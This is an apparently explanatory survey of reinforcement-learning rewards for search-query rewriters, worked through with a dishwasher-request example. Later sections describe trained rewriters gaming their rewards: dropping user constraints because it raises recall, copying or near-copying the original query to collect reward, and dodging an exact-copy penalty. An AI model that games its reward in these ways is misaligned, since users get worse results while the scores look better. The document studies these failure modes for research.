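DeepRetrieval writes out its reasoning before each query. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model to write the query directly, recall on PubMed was 13 percentage points lower. Early in that run, long queries happened to earn good rewards, so the model made them longer. By step 600, it was repeating phrases such as "ovarian atrophy" many times in one query. With reasoning, the model tried more varied queries and avoided getting stuck on long, repetitive ones. The reasoning became shorter as training went on, which fits the researchers' view that it mainly helped the model explore.

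The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers stopped the no-reasoning run early after its long queries made training and testing more than eight times slower. Reasoning also mattered much less when they trained models to write database queries, so the result may not apply to every search task.

#### Smaller gains with strong retrievers

Jiang and colleagues also used nDCG as the reward for ordinary document search. During training, they calculated it over the top 3,000 results because many early rewrites would have scored 0 on the top ten alone. The table gives nDCG@10 with the original query, then with DeepRetrieval's query.

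| Dataset | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 0.442, 0.664 | 0.825, 0.841 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 0.611, 0.631 | 0.700, 0.701 |
| SciFact (checking scientific claims) | 0.573, 0.646 | 0.645, 0.664 |
| MS MARCO, science questions | 0.388, 0.411 | 0.311, 0.361 |

The dense retriever for FEVER and HotpotQA was a version of BGE trained on questions from those datasets. It already worked well with the original wording, and a rewrite could easily make the results worse. GPT-4o's rewrites lowered the FEVER score from 0.825 to 0.738. For the science questions, the researchers used Contriever, which had no training on MS MARCO, and the gain was larger.

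A developer with a well-configured BM25 should expect less improvement than the table shows. Tu and colleagues report 0.679 for unmodified BM25 on SciFact, higher than DeepRetrieval's score after training, although the two studies may have used slightly different test questions or BM25 settings.

### Combining two retrieval scores

Tu and colleagues show their model ten documents from a first search before it rewrites the query. They begin with imitation. An untrained model writes ten rewrites for each of 200,000 MS MARCO queries, and the system keeps the rewrite of each that improves nDCG@10 most. The model learns to copy the 30,000 most successful ones. Reinforcement learning follows, using GRPO with groups of eight rewrites and the reward

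r = nDCG@10 + λ · recall@100,

where λ sets the importance of recall. Suppose one rewrite has an nDCG@10 of 0.60 and a recall@100 of 0.50, while another has 0.55 and 0.70. With λ at 0.1 the rewards are 0.65 and 0.62, so training favours the rewrite with the better top ten. With λ at 0.5 they are 0.85 and 0.90, and it favours the one that finds more documents. A high λ suits a system in which a second model reorders a hundred results. An agent that reads only the first five needs a low one.

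The researchers tested each stage of training separately. The table gives nDCG@10 on MS MARCO with Llama-3.2-3B as the rewriter.

| Query | BM25 | E5 (dense) | BGE (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original query | 0.228 | 0.418 | 0.413 |
| rewrites from the untrained model | 0.236 | 0.336 | 0.369 |
| after imitation only | 0.251 | 0.368 | 0.384 |
| after reinforcement learning only | 0.306 | 0.422 | 0.418 |
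| after both | 0.321 | 0.428 | 0.426 |

Reinforcement learning contributed more than imitation with all three retrievers. With the dense retrievers, though, it mostly reversed the losses that untrained rewriting caused. Untrained rewriting cut E5's score from 0.418 to 0.336, and full training brought it only 0.010 above the original query's score. These results combine ten rewrites for each query, so an agent that sends a single rewrite may gain less.

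### Known documents in place of the user's intent

*BRIDGE* (2026), which describes a rewriter for searches that involve images, sums up the reasoning behind these rewards: query quality is "best measured by retrieval outcome". A system can measure that outcome automatically, but only against documents or answers that someone has already marked as correct. In DeepRetrieval's formula, *I* stands for the user's intent, but in practice it consists only of these documents or answers.

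In the desmopressin example, the trained model's query requires the phrase "Randomized Controlled Trial", although the request doesn't limit the search to any type of study. Many systematic reviews include only randomised trials, so adding the phrase probably earned a higher reward in training. The narrower query would suit someone repeating such a review, but a doctor who also wanted case reports of side effects would miss them.

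Known answers can be an even looser substitute. On question-answering tasks, DeepRetrieval bases the reward on the rank of the first passage that contains an accepted answer. One question asks for the number of the Star Trek film called *The Wrath of Khan*, and the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two". A query could earn the reward by retrieving a passage that mentions two of something else.

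In an example from Tu and colleagues, the query is "definition of dignity for kids", and the passage marked as correct is a standard dictionary entry that also covers titles of nobility. The trained model's rewrite contains the entry's wording almost word for word, so it should retrieve that passage, but a child would probably find a simpler page more useful. The model is instructed to preserve the query's meaning, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does.

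A retrieval reward can therefore train a model to write queries that suit the people who marked the documents. The next two sections cover the mismatches this can cause, attempts to reward faithfulness too, and shortcuts such as putting a guessed answer in the query.

### Rewarding the final answer

DeepRetrieval scores one query at a time. An agent that searches in rounds also has to decide when to search, what to look for next and when to stop. *Search-R1* (2025) trains the model to make these decisions and write the queries together. The model alternates between reasoning and searching, and the reward depends on whether its final answer is correct. With two base models, average results were 41% and 20% better, in relative terms, than those of baselines that also used retrieval. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better queries and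 how much from better use of the results. *ReSearch* (2025) takes a similar approach with GRPO, and likewise gives the model no examples of reasoning steps to imitate.

This reward requires only questions with answers that a program can check, not marked documents. It also covers the whole task, so a query that retrieves an excellent page gets no reward if the agent misreads the page.

The drawback is that every query in a trajectory gets the same credit, based on the final answer. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a question, and three end in the correct answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the GRPO advantages are +0.58 for each successful attempt and −1.73 for the failed one. A successful attempt might include two useful queries and three repeats that found nothing, yet all five get +0.58. The failed attempt might have begun with the best query in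 any of the four attempts, but that query still gets −1.73. Over thousands of questions, useful queries should appear more often in successful attempts, so the model can still learn, but slowly.

If a model can answer a question without tools, it can send poor queries and still earn the full reward, and training will then encourage those queries. Filtering out such questions would reduce this problem.

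A reward based only on correctness also gives the model no reason to limit its searches. *A Picture of Agentic Search* studied two systems, including Search-R1, and found that agents often returned to queries they had already tried. A developer who wants fewer searches has to subtract from the reward for each one, but the agent may then stop before it has checked everything.

The dishwasher request has no single right answer, but a program could check the recommended machine's width, price and installation type against a product database. To check whether the machine is quiet, the program would need an agreed noise limit, since the user didn't give one.

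### Rewarding the evidence from each search

In *QREF*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward individual steps of a longer search. They first examined 300 trajectories from WebSailor, an open search agent, on BrowseComp questions. The agent sent its queries in batches, and they used GPT-4.1 to check each batch for three faults: leaving out a constraint the agent had already identified, being too vague, and repeating the same search in different words. About 47% of the 1,992 batches had at least one fault.

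WebSailor correctly answered 11 of the 41 questions for which no batch of queries had a fault (26.8%), and 16 of the other 259 (6.2%). Bad queries may well have caused some of the wrong answers. But harder questions also lead to longer searches, which have more chances to include a bad batch, so the difference overstates what better queries alone could achieve.

QREF adds a query refiner and a results filter to an existing agent without retraining it. The refiner, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, receives the question, the agent's latest reasoning and its batch of proposed queries, and rewrites the queries. The filter then removes irrelevant results before the agent reads them. The refiner was trained first to imitate rewrites by GPT-5.2 and then with PPO on live web search.

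#### How the step reward works

Each training example comes with a list of entities, such as names, that the agent needs to find at that step. The system runs both the agent's own queries and the refined ones. With ten results for a query, at least three have to mention an entity for it to count as found. Each entity then contributes to the reward:

- +1.0 if only the refined queries find it
- +0.1 if both batches find it
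- −0.8 if only the agent's own queries find it
- −0.2 if neither batch finds it

The reward is the average over all the entities. It becomes −1 if the refiner's output is empty or unreadable, or if the average is negative and at least half of the refined queries return no results.

Suppose the dishwasher agent is collecting machines to compare, and the list for this step contains Models A, B, C and D. The agent's own queries find A and B, while the refined queries find A and C. The reward is (0.1 − 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.025. If the refiner had left the queries alone, the reward would have been (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 4 = −0.05. Both sets of queries find two of the four machines, but the refiner earns a higher reward for changing them. This encourages it to look for something new, even if it loses something the agent would have found. If Model B was the best machine for this user, the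 reward understates the loss.

The step reward gives much more precise feedback than a reward for the final answer. It still scores each batch of queries as a whole, because an entity counts as found if any query in the batch finds it. It also requires someone to list the right entities for every training step.

#### What the training added

The table gives the share of BrowseComp questions that two agents answered correctly with different refiners. Every refiner worked together with the filter.

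| Refiner | WebSailor | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| none, and no filter | 10.8% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 15.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation and reinforcement learning | 17.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions only | 20.1% | 46.3% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained refiner came from imitation. The step reward added another one or two percentage points, and improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of agent and benchmark. It had a larger effect on the number of searches. Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 46.3 searches per BrowseComp question by itself, 29.6 with the imitation-trained refiner, and 20.5 after reinforcement learning with the step reward.

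The filter accounts for part of these results. With WebSailor on BrowseComp, the trained refiner alone raised accuracy from 10.8% to 12.9%, the filter alone raised it to 13.5%, and both together raised it to 17.6%. Better queries evidently helped more when the agent didn't have to read the irrelevant results.

GPT-5.2 did slightly better on BrowseComp without training, partly because it sent many more queries. Training a small refiner therefore makes the most sense when an agent searches so often that calling a large model before every search would be too slow or expensive.

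### Comparing the rewards

| Reward | What it needs | Credit to a single query | What it leaves unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score (DeepRetrieval, Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback) | known relevant documents or answers | direct, because each query has its own score | constraints that the known documents don't reflect; good use of the results |
| Final answer (Search-R1) | questions with answers a program can check | weak, because all queries in a trajectory share one result | good queries in a failed attempt; fewer searches |
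| Evidence at each step (QREF) | a list of what each step should find | fairly direct, but shared within a batch | useful pages that mention nothing on the list; the final answer |

A retrieval score is the simplest reward for an agent that sends one query per request over a collection with relevance judgements. It works less well for a long search, because a query can score highly by returning pages the agent has already read. A reward for each step could handle this if it gave no credit for anything found earlier. Scoring the final answer is the best check on the whole system, but a developer would need many training questions to learn much about individual queries.

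None of these rewards compares the queries directly with the user's request, though QREF's refiner receives the original question. After training, batches that left out a constraint the agent had identified in its reasoning were about a third as common as before. The analysis didn't count constraints the agent had missed. If the agent had overlooked the 45 cm gap, for example, a batch that left it out could go uncounted.

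### Moving to a different retriever

A developer may train a rewriter with one search engine and later switch to another. DeepRetrieval describes its framework as independent of the retriever, but it shows only that training improves results with both BM25 and dense retrievers, not that a model trained with one will work well with the other.

*When should I search more* (2026) suggests that a model trained to write queries for one retriever may not write good queries for another. Models trained with different retrievers learned to write different numbers of queries, in different styles. Those trained with BM25 tended to put all the relevant keywords in a single query, which may suit a dense retriever poorly. Rewrites that people preferred also retrieved worse than the model's own, so a developer can't judge how well a query suits a retriever just by reading it.

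The results from Tu and colleagues are more encouraging. They picked BM25 or E5 at random for each training example, which may have kept the model from adapting too closely to one retriever. They never used BGE in training. On six datasets from outside MS MARCO, average nDCG@10 rose from 0.379 to 0.442 with BM25, from 0.458 to 0.483 with E5, and from 0.501 to 0.509 with BGE. The rewrites helped only slightly with BGE, but it also had the highest starting score, which left less room for improvement.

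*Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) reports that a rewriter for conversations also works with other retrievers. On one set of conversations, replacing BM25 with either of two dense retrievers improved every score without retraining the rewriter. The learned queries are therefore usable with dense retrieval, but a better retriever might have improved the results of any reasonable query. Comparing the trained rewrites with the original queries on the new retriever would be a more informative test. The rewriter also worked on a conversational benchmark it had not seen in training.

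The number of results that count towards the reward also matters. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes models trained with a reward for placing the answer document in the top ten results, then tested on the top three. With a retrieval reward alone, the model's recall was 2.96 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on the top three, and it did worse than the baseline.

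### Requests with no single right answer

The same paper tests a reward that depends only partly on what a query retrieves. Experts wrote a rubric for grading the rewritten query itself on whether it matches the user's intent, names the right things, and is specific enough. In the test with the top three results, adding the rubric to the retrieval reward cut the loss from 2.96 percentage points to between 0.06 and 0.42. Performance was probably steadier because the rubric grades don't depend on how many results count.

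A rubric could help with the dishwasher request because a grader can check whether a query keeps the width, price and installation type without knowing which machine is best. But the experiment measured success by whether the search found a known answer document, and it used the same retriever throughout. The experiment shows that a rubric can make training more stable when the number of results changes, but not that the queries work with a new retriever or serve people whose requests have several good answers.

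## Why a higher retrieval score can mean a worse match to the request

A rewriter trained on retrieval scores learns to write queries that find the pages assessors marked as relevant. If the assessors worked from an incomplete description of what the user needs, the best-scoring query may not be the best one for the user. Suppose their description of the dishwasher request says only "a quiet dishwasher under €500", and ten pages in the collection meet it. Only two of the ten are for freestanding machines that fit a 45 cm gap, which is what the user needs.

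The query "quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500" returns two pages for machines that fit the request in its top five, along with three narrow machines that are too loud or too expensive. Only those two are among the ten pages counted as relevant, so its recall@5 is 0.2. The query "quiet dishwasher under €500" returns five quiet, affordable machines that are all too wide, but all five count as relevant, so its recall@5 is 0.5. A reward based on recall would train the model to leave out the width.

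### Intent drift across a whole search

Intent drift occurs when changes to the queries mean that the search as a whole no longer covers what the user asked for. A single query can leave out a constraint without causing drift. The agent might set the price limit in a shop's filter, search for the width separately, or check both on the product page before recommending a machine. The search has drifted only if no other step applies the missing constraint, or if the agent adds a condition the user never set.

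*Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), a study of how rewording a problem affects a language model's ability to solve it, requires that a reformulation not drop, weaken, add or replace constraints. This is a good standard for a complete search, but it would rule out many sensible individual queries. *Graph Query Generation with Constraint-guided Large Language Agents* (2026) describes a method that deliberately removes one constraint at a time when a database query misses known answers. Removing a constraint can only add results, so the missing answers may appear, along with more wrong ones. An agent that finds no suitable dishwasher under €500 could likewise search without the price limit to see what narrow machines cost, as long as it tells the user that they exceed the budget.

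The table shows four kinds of drift.

| Kind of drift | Example query | Problem if nothing corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| dropped constraint | quiet dishwasher under €500 | the machine may be too wide or built-in |
| added constraint | quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500 for small flat | suitable machines on other pages may rank too low |
| reversed constraint | built-in 45 cm dishwasher | the results are the type the user ruled out |
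| easier question | best quiet dishwashers 2026 | the agent finds well-reviewed machines instead of one that fits |

By checking the product pages at the end, the agent can rule out a machine that is too wide or built-in. It may also need to send another query, because checking those pages won't turn up a suitable machine that the search missed.

*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) uses "user intent drift" in a different sense, to mean that a user withdraws or replaces an earlier requirement. If the user in the dishwasher example later says that a built-in machine would be fine, the agent should stop excluding built-in machines.

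#### Mentioning a constraint is not enough

A constraint can appear in a query without affecting the answer. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 1,350 searches by five agents, linking each query to the earlier results it drew on and to the final answer. They then compared counting a constraint as covered if any query used it with counting it only if it appeared in the queries that led to the answer.

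Researchers tested how well two counts of coverage separated correct from incorrect searches. One count included every query, and the other included only queries in the main chain of evidence behind the answer. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct search has a higher count than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On BrowseComp, the AUC was 0.459 with every query included and 0.764 with only the main chain. On a set of web navigation questions, the figures were 0.568 and 0.680. A query that mentions "45 cm" is therefore weak evidence of coverage if the agent ignored its results.

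Even the better count doesn't show that the answer meets the constraints. In one search, an agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the musician Bruno Mars. It kept collecting facts about him even though the results contradicted the question. The search still scored well because its queries used the constraints in an orderly way.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, tracks which constraints the information seen so far has satisfied. It also gives credit when a query contains the required value and the right item remains in the results. This works on a site whose search function checks product details, but a general web search for "45 cm" can easily return a 60 cm machine.

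### The argument from proxies

Whether a search served the user is hard to measure, so recall and nDCG are used as proxies, which are measurable signals that stand in for it. Both are based on relevance judgements, which record one interpretation of a need. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) notes that test collections usually reduce relevance to whether a document is about the query's topic. A review of quiet dishwashers is on topic for this user even if every machine in it is 60 cm wide.

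Each measure is also based on an assumption about how people search. Precision@10, the share of the top ten results that are relevant, suits someone who looks only at the first page. A query may get no credit for finding a good page if nobody has judged that page's relevance.

These flaws matter more in training than in a comparison of two finished systems, because training repeatedly reinforces whichever queries score slightly higher. It can therefore make an agent more likely to leave out details such as the width, and to add phrases such as "for small flat" that suit only the typical user.

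#### How much of a higher score reaches the user

A simple model shows how far a score can overstate an improvement. Suppose each rewrite has a score

s = v + e,

where v is its value to the user and e is the error in the score. Value and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The system writes 16 rewrites and keeps the one with the highest score.

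The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.766 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414, so the expected best score is 1.766 × 1.414 = 2.50. To find the expected value of that rewrite, we need the share of the score's variance that comes from value:

E[v | s] = s · var(v) / (var(v) + var(e)).

Suppose a rewrite's retrieval score is its true value to the user plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A rewrite's expected value is then half its score. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 16 rewrites, the expected score is about 2.50 and the expected value is 1.25, so half of the apparent gain is error. If it picks from 1,000 rewrites, the expected score is 4.58 and the expected value is 2.29. Choosing from more rewrites therefore increases both the overstatement and the benefit to the user.

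The model therefore predicts that the score will exaggerate the gains, not that the user will be harmed. Further optimisation harms the user only if the error grows faster than the score. Suppose training moves the queries steadily in one direction, and their value to the user at score s is s − s²/4. The value rises from 0 to 1 as the score goes from 0 to 2, then falls back to 0 at a score of 4. At a score of 5 it is −1.25, so the user would have been better off without the training.

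That curve is invented, but training on the dishwasher request could produce a similar one. At first, removing polite phrases and adding shop vocabulary would raise both the score and the value. Once those improvements run out, the easiest way to raise the score further may be to drop the width from the query, which helps only the score.

A higher retrieval score can mean a worse match when the judgements omit a constraint in the request and queries that keep the constraint score lower, as in the recall example. This is more likely when training can produce new kinds of query, because the score may have matched users' needs only for ordinary queries. Using the same judgements throughout training makes the problem worse, because their gaps push every update in the same direction.

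### When a higher score is good evidence

A higher score is evidence that a rewrite serves the user better if the judgements reflect the user's full need. In the earlier scoring example, the assessors' statement included all four constraints, and the good rewrite scored higher because it ranked suitable pages higher. The user's own wording is often a poor query, so a rewrite can be very different from it and still serve the user better.

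Retrieval scores also detect when a search drifts off its subject. In *When More Reformulations Hurt*, V, Rathee and Anand (2026) added more and more GenQR reformulations to queries from TREC DL 2019. Recall@100 rose at first, then fell steadily as results from off-topic reformulations displaced relevant ones. The fall was visible because the relevance judgements were for the original queries.

ReformIR collects results for every reformulation and uses a slower, more accurate model to score a limited number of documents against the original query. It learns from these scores how much weight to give each reformulation. With this method, recall no longer fell as the number of reformulations grew. An agent using it should score the documents against the user's request. If the agent scored them against its own first query, such as "quiet dishwasher under €500", the ranking would still ignore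 the width the user asked for.

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting lowered nDCG@10 by more than 0.01 for 34.7% of the 648 financial questions in FiQA and improved it for 18.8%. One rewrite turned "How does 'taking over payments' work?", a personal finance question, into a question about e-commerce platforms. This mistake showed in the score because the relevance judgements reflected the original subject. If a rewrite dropped a constraint that the judgements had never included, the score would not show the loss.

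### Comparing scores with satisfaction and answers

Studies of people using search engines disagree on how closely retrieval scores track user satisfaction. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) reviews a 2008 study in which average precision, a score that rewards ranking relevant documents early, correlated strongly with users' success and satisfaction. But large differences in this score corresponded to only small differences in success and even smaller ones in satisfaction. The scores were also calculated for different queries from the ones participants wrote. Other studies found only a weak link between precision and satisfaction.

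The review suggests that effort may explain the disagreement. People with a poor search engine can find what they need by sending more queries, but they may be less satisfied. An agent sends those extra queries for its user, who may notice only a longer wait or a higher bill.

The choice of score matters too. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) compared offline scores with live results on a large recommendation platform. DCG, estimated in a way that corrects for bias in the logged data, tracked the live results closely, while the normalised version, nDCG, tracked them less closely. Recommendation differs from search, but the result is a reason not to assume that a gain in nDCG means an equal gain for users.

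Researchers studying agents have mostly compared retrieval with answer accuracy. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) tested two agents with three retrievers and found that better retrievers led to better answers and shorter reasoning. In *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, Search-R1 retrieved more useful information than a competing agent but didn't answer better, because it made poorer use of what it found.

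An accurate answer to a factual question may still not satisfy the user. *DailyReport* (2026) comes closer to the dishwasher case by splitting everyday search tasks into constraints, such as limits on place, time or quantity. It reports that its scores agreed strongly with real users' experience, which supports grading against constraints, but it grades the agent's final response rather than its queries. None of these studies tests whether raising an agent's nDCG makes the user more satisfied.

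### How often rewriting changes the intent

*WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured intent drift in WeChat's short-video search. The rewriter receives a short query and the user's recent searches and viewing history, and either rewrites the query or leaves it alone. The paper defines intent drift more narrowly than above, as a change that the history supports but the user doesn't currently want. An addition that the history doesn't support counts as a hallucination.

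For example, suppose someone searches for "crepe cake" after recently searching for videos of people eating cake. Adding "eating videos" to the query would be correct. Rewriting it as "how to make crepe cake" would be drift if the person had watched recipe videos in the past but didn't want a recipe now. Rewriting it as "dairy-free crepe cake recipe" would be a hallucination if nothing in the person's history mentioned dairy.

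The test included 12,528 searches in which the user's next query made the original need clearer. A language model compared each rewrite with that next query and the user's other behaviour. The model agreed with human reviewers 96.6% of the time on 500 rewrites.

The published drift rates are shares of all these searches, including those the system wrongly left unchanged, so they favour systems that rewrite few queries. The last column corrects for this by dividing each system's drift rate by the share of queries it rewrote.

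| Rewriter | Queries rewritten | Drift, share of all searches | Drift, share of rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, with reasoning | 76.5% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | 80.7% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| WeWrite-2B | 95.8% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| AWHCP-8B | 94.6% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| WeFair-2B | 94.5% | 5.4% | 5.7% |

WeWrite and AWHCP are earlier methods for training small query rewriters. 60% of AWHCP's reward comes from improved retrieval, so its high drift rate fits the argument that rewarding retrieval scores can produce queries that match the request less well. But Ren and colleagues had to adapt AWHCP from online shopping to video search, and it differs from WeFair in other ways, so the drift may have other causes.

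#### Testing a retrieval reward against users' own queries

Ren and colleagues ran a more direct test, also changing only the reward. They began with a 2-billion-parameter model trained by imitation. The basic reward was 2 for reproducing the user's next query exactly, 0.5 for correctly leaving a query unchanged, and 0 for anything else. One variant added 0.5 if the rewrite's top ten results contained a relevant video that the user later watched. Another added up to 0.5 for characters the rewrite shared with the user's next query.

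| Training | Correct overall | Correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 55.5% | 25.5% |
| exact-match reward | 70.4% | 55.4% |
| exact match plus watched videos | 46.1% | 15.9% |
| exact match plus similar wording | 46.6% | 13.8% |

The model performed worse with the retrieval bonus than with imitation training alone, even though the bonus depended on videos that users had chosen to watch. The bonus seems to have led the model to rewrite queries it should have left unchanged. The bonus for similar wording hurt performance almost as much, so the problem may be partial credit in general rather than just retrieval scores.

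The viewing data was useful at an earlier stage of training. The model reached 72.8% accuracy when it was trained first to favor rewrites that retrieved watched videos, and then with the exact-match reward. A retrieval signal can therefore help if a later stage corrects the model using what users typed.

In a ten-day live test against WeWrite, the version of WeFair that used only cached results increased clicks by 1.95% and reduced users' own query reformulations by 1.63%, both in relative terms. More clicks could mean only that the videos were more tempting. Fewer reformulations are better evidence that people found what they wanted, although some may have given up.

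These drift rates may not apply to agents, because WeFair mostly infers what short, ambiguous queries mean, whereas the dishwasher request includes explicit constraints. But WeFair did lose a constraint in one live example. A user who had been looking for a particular city's education bureau account typed "education account", and WeFair changed this to "Education Bureau video account". The rewrite left out the city, and the account disappeared from the top six results.

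Constraints can also disappear before an agent writes a query, when its software summarizes a long conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) checked 269 user constraints from coding conversations against such summaries, and a language model judged that the summaries contradicted only three. But a summary can omit a constraint without contradicting it, and the constraint may then be missing from every later query.

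### Automatic measures of drift

A common automatic check turns two queries into vectors and measures how close they are. In the search log that Ning and colleagues analysed, consecutive queries had an average similarity of 78% when the agent narrowed its search and 80% when it broadened it, so the check barely distinguishes adding a constraint from removing one. The overlap between the two queries' results was also the same for both moves.

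The distance between a query and the user's request can also be misleading. "Model A installation manual dimensions" is far from the dishwasher request, but it's a useful query once the agent has found Model A. "Built-in 45 cm dishwasher" is much closer to the request but is for the wrong type of machine. A large distance can be a reason to review a query, but a query close to the request may still be wrong.

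Counting changed words has the same weakness. In the FiQA experiment, 96.0% of the rewrites that lowered the score replaced at least one word, but so did 95.9% of those that raised it.

#### The faithfulness gate

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* builds a word count into the reward. It multiplies the retrieval score by a "faithfulness gate", which lowers the reward when a rewrite loses too many of the user's words:

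gate = 0.4 + 0.6 · min(1, (0.5 · Intent + 0.5 · Entity) / 0.8).

Intent is the share of the question's content words that the rewrite keeps, and Entity is the share of the question's names, numbers and dates that it keeps. A second gate penalises badly formed queries.

If we ignore "under" and "not" as function words, the dishwasher request has seven content words: "quiet", "dishwasher", "45", "cm", "gap", "€500" and "built-in". Two of these are numbers. The table applies the formula to six possible queries.

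| Query | Content words kept | Numbers kept | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500 for small flat | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| quiet built-in dishwasher for 45 cm gap under €500 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| built-in 45 cm dishwasher | 4 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 0.80 |
| quiet dishwasher under €500 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 |
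| slimline freestanding low-noise dishwasher max €500 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 0.69 |

The query "built-in 45 cm dishwasher" shares most of the request's content words but reverses its meaning. It still scores higher than the "slimline" query, which expresses the request in the terms shops use. The longer built-in query gets the maximum score. The gate also ignores added words, so adding "for small flat" doesn't lower the score.

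The gate penalises dropped constraints, but not always enough. In the example at the start of this section, leaving out the width and installation type raised recall from 0.2 to 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by the gate of 0.75 gives about 0.37, which is still above 0.2, so training would favour the query that omits those constraints. Even a query that shares no words with the request would keep 40% of its retrieval score.

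Trained with the gated retrieval reward alone, the rewriter placed an answer document in the top three for 71.94% of test questions, against 71.91% for the users' unchanged questions. For the top ten, the rewriter did worse, at 81.96% against 83.32%. Adding the experts' rubric raised the best results to 74.00% for the top three and 83.94% for the top ten. All of these training runs used the gate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gate reduced drift.

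The rubric should catch reversals better because a language model grades whether each rewrite preserves the user's need. But this criterion makes up only 35% of the rubric score. In the run where the rubric supplied 30% of the total reward, losing every point for intent would lower the total by 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105. Retrieval supplied the other 70%, so a reversed query that kept its other rubric points would still receive a higher total reward if it raised the retrieval part by more than 0.15 before weighting. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to any query that the grader marks as reversing a constraint, but this would depend on how reliably the grader recognises reversals.

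## How relevance scores are gamed

Gaming means raising a proxy, such as a relevance score, in a way that doesn't serve the user, whether or not anyone intends it. It can happen even when the relevance judgements cover the whole request. A rewriter may stick to a safe query instead of looking for a better one, or put an answer it learned in training into the query. Developers may tune a system to suit the language model that grades it, and website owners may rewrite their pages to match the queries agents send.

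### Copying the original query

A rewriter receives the original query as input, so it can return that query unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *SAGE* that models trained by reinforcement learning often do this. The researchers noticed it while reproducing earlier methods, including DeepRetrieval, with nDCG@10 as the reward and a version of BGE as the retriever.

On HotpotQA, the original queries scored 0.663. Rewrites from Qwen3-4B, before its further training, scored 0.637, and those from the larger Qwen3-8B scored only 0.430. As in DeepRetrieval's original tests, rewriting HotpotQA questions was risky because BGE had been trained on questions from that dataset.

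Suppose a model writes four queries for one question. A copy of the original gets a reward of 0.66, and three real rewrites get 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. GRPO gives the copy an advantage of +1.23 and the rewrites +0.45, −0.19 and −1.49, so training favours the copy. Eventually all four queries may be copies. They then get the same reward and the model learns nothing more from the question, even if a query it never tried would have scored 0.80.

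Wang, Zhang and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They rewrote the prompt, which in earlier work had told the model to keep the query if it found nothing better, so that it encouraged new queries. They also subtracted a penalty p from the reward of exact copies:

final reward = reward − p if the rewrite is identical to the original query, and the unchanged reward otherwise.

The table shows the effect of each change on HotpotQA, with p at 0.02. Elsewhere the paper gives p as 0.05.

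| Training set-up | nDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| prompt that says to keep a good query | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| prompt that encourages new queries | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| the same prompt, with the penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The paper calls an explicit penalty necessary, but here the new prompt accounted for all the improvement. The penalty can also reward the model for making a good query worse. With a penalty p of 0.05, a copy of the original query that scores 0.66 gets a reward of 0.61, so a rewrite that scores 0.62 gets a higher reward even though its results are worse.

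#### Near-copies

The penalty applies only to exact copies. A rewrite that just drops a question mark avoids the penalty, even though a dense retriever gives both versions almost the same vector. The 99.8% in the table counts every change, however small, so it doesn't measure how many rewrites were meaningfully different.

In one near-copy reported by Jiang and colleagues, DeepRetrieval rewrote the question "What is another term for the pivot mounting?" as "The alternative term for the pivot mounting, which is the pivot mounting". A developer can catch many near-copies by ignoring punctuation, capitals and common words when comparing the rewrite with the original question, or by checking whether both return the same documents.

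Rewarding only the improvement over the original query makes no difference with GRPO, because it subtracts the original query's score from the reward of every rewrite of a question. GRPO compares each reward with the average for that question's rewrites, so the subtraction cancels out.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on part of SAGE's results. SAGE has the model choose one of five strategies, such as adding related concepts or removing redundant phrases, and report its choice with each rewrite. The table compares results for three versions of the reward, the original queries, and DeepRetrieval, which the researchers retrained on the same model.

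| Query | HotpotQA, nDCG@10 | NFCorpus (medical searches), nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| original query | 0.663 | 0.368 |
| DeepRetrieval, retrained | 0.668 | 0.368 |
| SAGE, plain nDCG reward | 0.689 | 0.378 |
| SAGE, reward divided by the strategy's rank | 0.696 | 0.397 |
| SAGE, reward minus a baseline | 0.692 | 0.404 |

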